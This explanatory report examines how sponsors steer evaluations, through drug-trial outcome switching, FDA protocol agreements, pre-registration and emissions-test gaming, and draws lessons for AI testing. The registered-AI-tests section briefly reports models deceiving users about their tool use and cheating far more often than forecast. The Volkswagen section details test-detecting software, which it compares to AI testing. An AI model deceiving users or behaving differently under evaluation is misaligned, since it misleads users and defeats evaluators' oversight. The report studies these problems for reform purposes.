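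Keller and colleagues, and later GSK, discounted unfavourable differences that were not statistically significant. On a standard test, a difference of 5 patients to 1 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2), while 11 to 2 would be significant (p is about 0.02). The choice of coding system could therefore determine whether they discounted the harm. Le Noury and colleagues did not test the harms for statistical significance because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results.

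Their own count also involved judgement, and they acknowledged that classifying a few cases in other reasonable ways would change it. They also acknowledged that some of them had joined the project because they already doubted the 2001 conclusions. They made their data available so that others could check their work. GSK had given them access to about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only through a remote desktop that was so slow to use that they examined the records of just 93 of the 275 patients.

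This evidence took years to emerge. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud (*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*). Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) used documents from litigation to show that the trial had failed on all eight outcomes in its protocol (*Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*). GSK maintained that the article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". The journal added a formal expression of concern in 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025) but has not retracted the article. A judge has since dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

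### How often published trials depart from their plans

Study 329 became notorious because lawyers and researchers obtained its documents. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) examined how common outcome switching was by comparing the protocols of 102 trials, approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995, with the articles that followed. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant results on effectiveness as for nonsignificant ones, and 4.7 times as high for significant results on harms. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, 86% of those who answered denied that there were any, despite clear evidence that there were.

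Other samples gave somewhat lower figures. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* found that between 40% and 62% of studies had changed, introduced or omitted a primary outcome. A later study by Chan, described in *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, found that in 25 of 42 trials, researchers analysed the primary outcome differently from the protocol and did not acknowledge it. These samples include trials without a commercial sponsor, so a financial interest can't be the only cause.

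Besides switching outcomes, a sponsor can make a drug look better by leaving a whole trial unpublished. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could measure this in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* because companies seeking US approval must give the FDA their protocols and results. They examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA, which judged each trial by the primary outcome in its protocol, considered 38 positive and 36 negative or questionable. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 appeared in journals. Of the other 36, companies and researchers left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that conveyed a positive result, and published 3 as negative. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51% in the FDA's analysis. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than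 the FDA's data did.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the articles or editors had rejected them. Some of the "unpublished" trials had appeared in publications that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* traced 32 trials with no article of their own and found 23 in such publications. Only 22% of the trials published solely in this way had their own result reported for the original question, whether the drug beat a placebo. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine contributed to 44 combined publications. The number of publications is therefore a poor measure of whether anyone can find a trial's result.

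### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

Researchers on the COMPare project at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine tested whether journals would correct switched outcomes if someone pointed them out. In late 2015 they began checking every new trial in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. They compared each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if that was unavailable, the trial's first entry in a public registry. Among 67 trials, they found 354 unreported planned outcomes and 357 undisclosed new ones, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*.

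Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) reported in *COMPare* that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction letter. They sent all 58 letters, and the journals published 23, half of them after more than three months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* published letters but objected to COMPare's method. They argued that early registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that COMPare ignored legitimate amendments made after a trial had started. The complaint is reasonable in some cases, but an article should still mention the amendment so that readers can judge it.

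The journals had adopted a good rule, but nobody had the job of enforcing it, and many of the researchers who had run the trials misunderstood it. In a companion paper on the researchers' replies, Goldacre and colleagues found that some thought they could specify outcomes after a trial had begun, and others did not realise that they had to declare changes in the article. Some attacked the COMPare team personally or argued that readers should simply trust the researchers.

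### Winning by choosing the dose

COMPare would have found nothing wrong with a trial that followed a biased protocol. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) studied such trials in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, a review of direct comparisons between newer antipsychotic drugs, the main treatment for schizophrenia. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports they found. In 90% of the sponsored studies, the overall result favoured the sponsor's own drug, so trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid.

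The three results in the title can't all be true of the drugs in general, but each could be true under the conditions of its own trial. Heres and colleagues identified doses, the speed of dose increases, entry criteria, statistical methods and the wording of results as possible sources of bias. A company can make a rival drug look ineffective by giving too little of it, or hard to tolerate by giving too much or raising the dose too fast. It can recruit patients who have already failed to improve on the rival. If the rival is known to cause weight gain, the company can make weight a main outcome.

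Study 329's dosing rules may have favored paroxetine over imipramine. The protocol required doctors to raise every imipramine patient's dose to 200 milligrams a day within four weeks, even if the patient was already improving. The average dose reached about 206 milligrams, compared with 140 in the company's earlier trials in adults, and Le Noury and colleagues considered it high for adolescents. Almost a third of the imipramine group stopped treatment because of side effects, compared with about a tenth of the paroxetine group. Keller and colleagues then recommended drugs of paroxetine's type partly because of their safer side-effect profile. Imipramine does have real risks to the heart, so a lower dose might not have reversed the comparison.

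The sponsor of such a trial can name the doses beforehand, publish the plan in a registry, follow the protocol at every step, report every outcome and still get the result it designed the trial to produce. To prevent this, someone has to challenge the design before the trial starts.

### A protocol negotiated with the regulator

Since 1997, US law has let sponsors agree on a trial's design with the FDA in advance, through a procedure called Special Protocol Assessment. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) describes the procedure.

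The sponsor proposes the trial design. It normally meets the FDA first to explain how the trial fits into its plans for the drug, then submits a complete protocol, including the statistical analysis, with specific questions. It must justify the dose, the comparison treatment, the outcomes, the length of treatment and the precautions against bias. A sponsor that wants no comparison group must explain why a controlled trial would be unethical or impractical. The FDA does not accept requests about clinical trials that have already begun. It aims to answer 90% of requests within 45 days and may consult outside experts, generally in private.

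The FDA responds with a letter stating whether it agrees with the proposed trial design. An agreement covers only the critical elements, such as who can take part, the dose, the outcomes and the planned analyses. The FDA cannot impose a design. A sponsor that fails to get agreement can revise its protocol, ask for a meeting, or run the trial anyway and have the agency judge the results later. An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still has to weigh all the evidence about the drug.

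Once the trial starts, the FDA can change the agreement only with the sponsor's written consent, or if the director of the responsible division identifies "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. The issue must have come to light after testing began. The guidance gives four examples:

- New data cast doubt on whether the agreed outcome matters to patients.
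- A safety concern appears with the drug or with others of its type.
- Doctors fundamentally change how they diagnose or treat the disease.
- The sponsor gave false information or omitted relevant facts, and this undermines a critical part of the design or the protection of patients.

If the sponsor changes the primary outcome or the patient population without the FDA's consent, the agreement no longer binds the agency. Before the FDA withdraws an agreement, it must explain its reasons in writing and offer a meeting, and the sponsor can appeal. The FDA's main drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1% of them.

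This procedure deals with two problems from the economic models discussed earlier. The FDA can object to a weak test before anyone runs it, unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The sponsor also gets a standard that the FDA can't casually raise later, which Henry and Ottaviani found better for both sides than open-ended demands.

### When the FDA withdrew its agreement with Amarin

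The drug company Amarin had an agreement for a trial called ANCHOR. The trial tested Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug, in patients who were taking statins to lower their cholesterol but still had high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The primary outcome was the change in triglycerides. Doctors care about triglycerides mainly because high levels are associated with heart attacks and strokes, so the trial used a blood test as a proxy for the risk of both.

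Amarin reported in 2011 that Vascepa had met the primary outcome. In October 2013, the FDA withdrew the agreement. According to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013), the agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to show that a drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients. By then, large trials of other triglyceride-lowering drugs had failed to show that adding them to statins prevented heart attacks.

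Amarin appealed, complaining that the FDA had not asked its committee of outside advisers to vote on the use of the drug that the agreement covered. Amarin said it believed the committee would have voted in its favour. The FDA's division refused in January 2014 to restore the agreement (BioCentury, *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA*, 2014). Amarin's shares fell 24% that day. The division did accept that Amarin's data justified testing whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events, according to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall As FDA Won’t Reinstate SPA*.

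Amarin was already running such a trial. *Cardiovascular Risk Reduction with Icosapent Ethyl for Hypertriglyceridemia* (Bhatt, Steg and colleagues, 2019) reported that 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had a cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0% on placebo. The FDA approved the drug for this use in December 2019.

Vascepa's later success doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to reject the proxy. Nicholls, Lincoff and colleagues (2020) tested another fish-oil drug in *Effect of High-Dose Omega-3 Fatty Acids vs Corn Oil*. The drug lowered triglycerides but did not reduce cardiovascular events. Some critics think the placebos partly explain the different results. Amarin had used mineral oil, which may have slightly harmed the comparison group, while the other trial used corn oil.

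The FDA could withdraw from its agreement with Amarin because of new evidence, but not arbitrarily. Amarin still had reason to feel cheated, since it had run the trial the FDA agreed to and got the result it needed. But without the ability to withdraw, the FDA would have had to keep treating lower triglycerides as proof of a benefit after the evidence for that had weakened.

### What AI testers can and cannot borrow

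AI tests are much easier to repeat than drug trials. Nobody could ethically give the Study 329 drugs to hundreds more depressed teenagers to settle a dispute, so Le Noury and colleagues had to work from old records. If a developer and an evaluator disagree about the harness or the token limit in an automated test, the evaluator can run it both ways, as ARC Prize did, provided it still has access to the model. Being able to rerun trials this way would have resolved many of the disputes over antipsychotic doses. AI trials with human volunteers are harder to repeat, more like drug trials.

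AI developers can also choose which results to report more easily than drug companies can, because they can repeat a test in an afternoon without telling anyone. A drug company needs years and many patients for each extra trial, and the FDA may know about it.

AI testing also has no settled outcome measure. The Hamilton scale has faults, but psychiatrists on both sides of the Study 329 dispute accepted it, and the protocol stated how many points would matter. Evaluators have no comparable scale for how close a model is to enabling a catastrophic cyberattack. Their scores are proxies, as triglycerides were, and new tools or longer runs can make a proxy obsolete within months. An agreement on an AI protocol would therefore need a clause like the one the FDA used against Amarin, and evaluators would probably use it far more often than the FDA has. The FDA's rule on omitted facts would also be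 useful, because it would let an evaluator withdraw from an agreed token limit after learning that the developer had known the model did much better with more tokens.

A weak test can help an AI developer, but it usually hurts a drug company, which has to show that its drug works and so shares the FDA's interest in a trial large enough to detect a benefit. An evaluator therefore has to check a developer's draft protocol for weakness more carefully than the FDA checks a drug company's plan to prove a benefit, and needs time to do so. The FDA allows itself 45 days just to review a protocol, while METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1.

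## Did registering study plans in advance solve the problem?

Pre-registration only partly solved the problem. It seems to have worked best where researchers wrote a specific plan and someone compared it with the published report. It did much less where researchers only had to file something. Medicine has used it for about twenty years and psychology for about ten, and some AI researchers have now begun to register their own tests.

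### What a registered plan takes away

A pre-registered plan covers the hypothesis, the measures, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical analysis. Researchers deposit it with a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework (OSF), which keeps a dated copy that anyone can later compare with the study's report.

A complete plan rules out all four freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated. It also prevents the problem Gelman and Loken call forking paths, provided it states what the researchers will do if the data come out differently. But it can't stop researchers from registering a study after they've run it, which is much easier to do with an AI test than with a heart trial.

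### Three reforms

In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register randomised trials as a condition of publication. *Forty years of changes in scientific publishing* explains that the editors worried about authors choosing whichever outcomes turned out to be significant. Journals can enforce the rule by rejecting unregistered trials, but it only affected researchers who wanted to publish.

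A 2007 US law went further and required sponsors to post their results in ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not they published an article. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law does not cover observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments or the earliest drug trials. The detailed regulations did not take effect until January 2017.

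Psychologists and neuroscientists developed a stricter version, the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013. Researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, and reviewers can demand changes to the design. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. After acceptance, they can make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

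### Fewer positive results

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit.

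In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If those 12 included neither of the 2 successes, researchers free to choose their outcome measure afterwards could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 trials, or 56%, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. Two were harder to dismiss than the rest. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the funding institute had become more directly involved in running the trials. The other three seemed less likely. The share of trials that compared the drug with a placebo, rather than an effective treatment, barely changed. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, so a drop in their involvement didn't seem to explain the fall. Regulators had already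 approved all the treatments, so a shortage of promising new drugs also seemed unlikely.

The success rate may also have fallen because fewer of the later trials used a proxy as the primary outcome, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. Proxies are usually easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. By a rough count from their list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a proxy, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

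Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so most of these researchers probably registered partway through. They could still commit themselves before seeing the results, but that is a weaker form of pre-registration. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and a success rate of 8% is probably not typical of registered trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

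*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The second figure is implausibly high. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), a study of sports science, explains why. Researchers commonly plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis were correct, about a fifth of such studies should fail to support the hypothesis they test.

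Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two in psychology, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues. Both grouped registered reports with studies whose authors had only deposited a plan. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies linking the brain to psychological traits, and only 26 of them mentioned a pre-registration.

| Comparison | What counted as positive | Registered | Not registered |
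| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | First hypothesis supported | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Positive result | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues, psychology | Positive result | 48% | 66% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Hypothesis fully supported | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | At least one significant link | 80.8% | 97.1% |

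The gap is by far the largest for registered reports. That fits the idea that review before the study explains most of the gap, but registered reports differ in other ways too. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, including when they try to repeat someone else's finding. Schäfer and Schwarz also found that typical effects were about equally small in registered reports (0.18) and other pre-registered studies (0.22), compared with 0.36 in unregistered ones. On that measure, most of the difference seems to be associated with depositing a plan.

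A drop in positive results also doesn't show that the results are more accurate. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviewed 105 studies of attempts to make research more reliable. Only 15 directly tested whether other researchers could reproduce or repeat the results. Five of the 105 concerned pre-registration and two concerned registered reports. There is fairly good evidence that registration reduces selective reporting, but little direct evidence that it makes findings more reproducible.

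### Missing results and unread plans

Sponsors missed the 2007 law's deadline for posting results in most of the trials it covered. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked the whole registry in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. The law requires sponsors to post results within one year of the last patient's final check on the primary outcome. Sponsors had met that deadline for 41% of the trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%.

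Regulators could have fined a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. For the 1,523 trials still without results, the fines would have come to over $15 million a day, yet DeVito and colleagues found no sign of enforcement. Compliance had stopped improving in July 2018. Drug companies did better than universities, and trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reported on time.

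Trial results missing from a registry may still have been reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had reported results somewhere within five years for 81% of them, but had posted a summary in the registry for only 46%. They had registered 64% of the trials before they began.

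In psychology, the problem was instead that nobody read the plans. *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, gave a badge to articles with a pre-registered study but did not review the plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) collected the 38 plans behind the first 23 articles with this badge. It excluded 11 because it was unclear which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis.

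Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed the plan exactly and 1 disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. The most common were in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

Some of these deviations were trivial, and Claesen and colleagues do not treat them as evidence of manipulation. Researchers told them that they had followed reviewers' suggestions, made typing errors in the plan, or left out details they thought irrelevant. One study that did disclose its deviation had planned for 80 children and recruited 81 by mistake. But when a plan was vague, Claesen and colleagues assumed the study had followed it, so the true number of deviations may be higher. This also means that researchers can pass such a check more easily by writing vaguer plans.

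More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Bennett and colleagues found that of 134 pre-registered sports science papers from 2024 that stated a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had registered a different hypothesis or none.

The most embarrassing failure involved some of the reform's advocates. Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects in social and behavioural science and replicated them. They credited good practices, including pre-registration, and UC Santa Barbara presented the work as proof that such practices make high replicability achievable. Protzko's co-authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration.

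*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after two critics pointed out that its authors said they had registered the analyses behind its main claim but had not. According to the retraction notice, quoted in the post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the authors also chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica, the computer scientist who wrote the post, reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation. She looked for the pilot studies' registrations and found only a handful.

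The critics could discover this because the project's files were public, so the registry worked as intended. But the journal published the paper even though its reviewers had asked about the pilot studies. Correcting the record then took an investigation of more than seven months.

### Does a fixed plan punish discovery?

Some researchers object that pre-registration discourages people from following up on unexpected results. Claesen and colleagues agree that rigidly following a plan can hold back science, and that following a faulty one is bad judgement. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that AI journals and conferences should require pre-registration, acknowledges that researchers report more stress and longer projects when they pre-register, although on balance they recommend it.

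The usual reply is that researchers can report both kinds of analysis if they label the planned one as a test and whatever they noticed along the way as an idea for someone to test next. Registered reports explicitly allow this. For example, when Bennett and colleagues found too few articles from the lowest-ranked journals in their own study, they combined two groups, explained the change and still published the analysis they had planned.

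Some evidence suggests that the format doesn't produce duller work. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The experiment could only compare finished papers, though, so it left out projects that researchers abandoned because the plan was too much trouble.

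The objection has less force for dangerous-capability evaluations. A confirmed break-in refutes a safety claim even if it happened in an unplanned run. An unplanned analysis deserves more suspicion when it makes a worrying result look harmless. A registered plan is therefore mainly a check on reassuring conclusions, and it need not stop evaluators from exploring.

### Four conditions

Registration worked best when the plan was specific, an outside body dated it, someone compared it with the report, and departing from it without permission carried a penalty. Registered reports are designed to meet all four conditions, since the editor who approved the plan also reads the result and can withdraw the promise to publish. The FDA's Special Protocol Assessment comes close.

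The 2007 law required dated registration and provided for a penalty, but regulators didn't impose it. The badge at *Psychological Science* required a plan dated by an outside registry, but no one was responsible for comparing the plan with the published paper. The COMPare team made that comparison for medical trials, but it couldn't make journals publish its letters.

Nobody has tested the four conditions separately, so this is an inference from a few cases. Even with registered reports, some journals had not made the accepted plans available, according to an earlier survey that Claesen and colleagues cite. They still expect review to work better than leaving disclosure to authors. Review may also take less work as researchers build tools for comparing registrations with papers, such as *RegCheck* (2026).

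### Registered tests of AI models

OpenAI has registered one study of its own models in unusual detail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ordinary use. They took real conversations with earlier models, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. They registered a test of whether these forecasts would beat two simpler ones, one made by assuming that every rate would match the previous model's and one based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

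The team filed its first forecasts on OSF on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the method and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the registered figures for the simpler forecasts. Both errors had favoured OpenAI's new method.

The table gives the p-value for each version. Lower values are stronger evidence that the new method beat the simpler one.

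| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filed before release, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed before seeing outcomes, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues reported all three rows, though publishing only the middle one could have let them claim a clear win over the difficult prompts. They wrote that the first comparison had failed and that readers should not treat the second as confirmed, because they had made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. They also reported their worst miss, a form of cheating that was 21 times as common as they had forecast.

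This is a good example of a developer using registration against its own interest. The study still depends on trust on one point, because OpenAI held the data and outsiders can't verify that nobody looked at them before 21 April. The study tested a forecasting method and did not set a danger threshold that could have delayed the release.

Independent researchers have registered plans for other AI tests and, as in psychology, have followed some parts and departed from others. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing its registered plan with what was done. The plan called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. The study also used pilot data that the plan had excluded, and skipped a check on whether its automated scoring agreed with physicians. These are large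 departures, but readers know about them because the paper lists them.

Researchers who test commercial models may also have to change a plan for reasons they can't control. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a registered study of AI systems that grade essays, one model's provider restricted access to it partway through. The researchers recorded the change and reported one analysis both with and without that model. They also published a log of every change that affected a claim, and acknowledged that one hypothesis had failed as registered.

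*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a more automated approach. Before testing three leading models, the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in a version-control system, which records every change to a file. Their software also stopped if the provider returned a different model from the one in the plan. These steps make a plan very specific, but the owner of a version history can rewrite it undetected unless someone else holds a copy. Depositing the plan with an outside party is therefore still safer.

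None of these methods shows how many trial runs came before the plan. Some critics consider pre-registration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap reruns make it more necessary, because researchers can try so many versions. It proposes a form on which researchers disclose how many prompts and which models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The form would help when researchers are honest, but a registry cannot check their answers.

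*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a neater solution by registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researchers tried their methods on 14 existing models, then registered the full procedure on 25 March 2026, with a rule for which future models would count. The main test used Grok 4.20, and the follow-ups used five later models. The researchers could not have run the test on any of these six models before registering it.

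Registering a study plan before a model's release works for outsiders, who get the model only when the developer releases it. The developer has early checkpoints months earlier and can test them privately. To provide the same protection, it would have to register its plan before it had a checkpoint worth testing, or let someone inspect its records of earlier runs.

Two proposals address dangerous capabilities directly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation of the results in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A statement of what results would have changed Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4 would have answered the critics who could not work out the company's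 threshold.

A public plan for a bioweapons test could help an attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes that AISI run a secure registry for studies of how much AI helps people do harm, with restricted access and an independent review of each plan before data collection. The registry would provide independent evidence of the plan's date, and the review would check the design early. But the public could not compare a secret plan with the report, so AISI or another body with access would have to do that and publish what it found.

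## How did carmakers come to control the conditions of emissions tests?

Pre-registration lets researchers write their own plan, whereas car regulators wrote the test protocol themselves, published it and made every manufacturer follow it. Carmakers still got flattering results. Most did so legally by using leeway in the rules, but Volkswagen broke the law with software that detected the test and kept the exhaust clean only during the test.

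### A driving cycle and a choice of examiner

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stays in place while its wheels turn on rollers called a chassis dynamometer. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American cycle imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles (Contag, Li and colleagues, *How They Did It*). Regulators publish the details so that anyone can repeat the test and compare cars fairly. Manufacturers therefore know in advance exactly how their cars will be driven in the test.

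Europe used a gentler schedule, the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted just under 20 minutes. It was last amended in the 1990s and was not designed to measure fuel consumption.

A carmaker needed approval for each new type of car from only one national authority, in a country of its choice, and could then sell that type throughout the European Union. An authority that interpreted the rules strictly could lose work to a more lenient one in another country. The carmaker also chose and paid the technical service, the company that ran or witnessed the tests for the authority. Standards could slip under this system without any bribery, and experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that who pays auditors affects what they find.

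### What the old rules allowed

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that climate foundations help to fund, has tracked the results since 2012. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) lists the legal freedoms and estimates how much each kind contributed to the gap between official and real fuel use.

Manufacturers could prepare the test car. They could run it in beforehand to reduce friction in its moving parts, and fit early parts that differed from those in the cars customers bought. They could start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine did less work to recharge it. Air conditioning and entertainment systems stayed off or counted only in part.

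Carmakers could also influence the road load, the combined force of air resistance and tyre friction that a car has to overcome. The laboratory has to set its rollers to imitate this force. To find the right setting, a driver takes the car up to speed on an outdoor track, lets it coast and measures how quickly it slows. The manufacturer could choose the tyres, track and weather for this coast-down test. If the car rolled unusually far, the rollers resisted less in every later laboratory test. TNO (2015), a Dutch research institute, ran coast-down tests to examine the effects of wheel alignment, vehicle weight and weather.

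Laboratory temperature affected the results because a cold engine burns more fuel. The old rules set it at 20 to 30°C, warmer than it is during most driving in Europe. When the EU later had to convert results from its new test into old-cycle values, it had to allow for air temperature, battery charge, tyre pressure and tyre tread, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1152* (2017).

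The rules also had to allow tolerances, because no driver can follow a speed schedule perfectly and no instrument is exact. A skilled driver could use less fuel by smoothing the accelerations while staying within the permitted margin. The manufacturer could then declare a carbon dioxide value up to 4% below the measured one.

Each of these margins had a sensible purpose. Honest errors would fall on both sides and roughly cancel, but a manufacturer could use every margin in the same direction. Suppose it finds ten ways to lower measured fuel use by 2% each. The official figure falls to 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of what it would have been, and real fuel use is about 22% above the official figure. All ten steps could be lawful, and each would look minor on its own. A token limit, a simple harness and an early checkpoint can add up in the same way in an AI test.

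Tietge and colleagues attributed more than half of the 2014 gap to the tests on rollers and about a quarter to road load. About a tenth came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel in the test cycle than on the road. Another tenth came from equipment that the test did not cover.

### From 8% to 39%

The ICCT compared official values with fuel records from drivers, company fleets and car magazines. It expressed the gap as the percentage by which real carbon dioxide emissions, which are proportional to fuel use, exceeded the official value. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), which used data on about 1.3 million cars, found that the gap grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. It stopped growing after 2015.

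Over the same period, official average emissions fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. With the gap added back, they fell only 10%, from roughly 184 to 165 grams.

People who record their fuel use may not be typical drivers. That could affect the gap in any one year, but it would explain the growth only if they became less typical each year. The ICCT also found that the gap for a model tended to jump when the manufacturer redesigned it. A redesign brings a new approval test, while the owners' driving habits presumably stay much the same, so the jumps suggest manufacturers were getting better at the test.

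Carmakers had a stronger reason to control test conditions after 2009, when the EU set mandatory carbon dioxide targets with penalties. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, but then began falling by 3% to 4% a year, and manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early. As Tietge and colleagues pointed out in 2015, a company that reported realistic values would have put itself at a disadvantage. An AI developer that tests its model more rigorously than its rivals do faces the same problem.

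None of this was necessarily illegal, and the ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) said its analysis was not meant to incriminate anyone. Most of it resembles what is called quiet selection in AI testing.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's case concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm health, rather than fuel use. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits were about to take effect. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that supervisors had realised they could not build a car that both met the limits and appealed to enough buyers.

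The difficulty was partly that feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the car's soot filter. In normal driving with full emission controls, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000, according to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite.

The engineers adapted an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. If temperatures and air pressure were consistent with a test when the car started, the software switched on the cleaner settings. It then tracked the distance the car had travelled over time and compared it with up to seven stored patterns, which were based on the official driving cycles and allowed a margin on either side. The clean settings stayed on as long as the car matched at least one pattern. Once it had strayed outside all of them, the software switched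 to the settings for ordinary driving, which relaxed the emission controls.

Some engineers objected. In November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead anyway and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they recognised a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since drivers don't turn it during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed this change in cars already on the road, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

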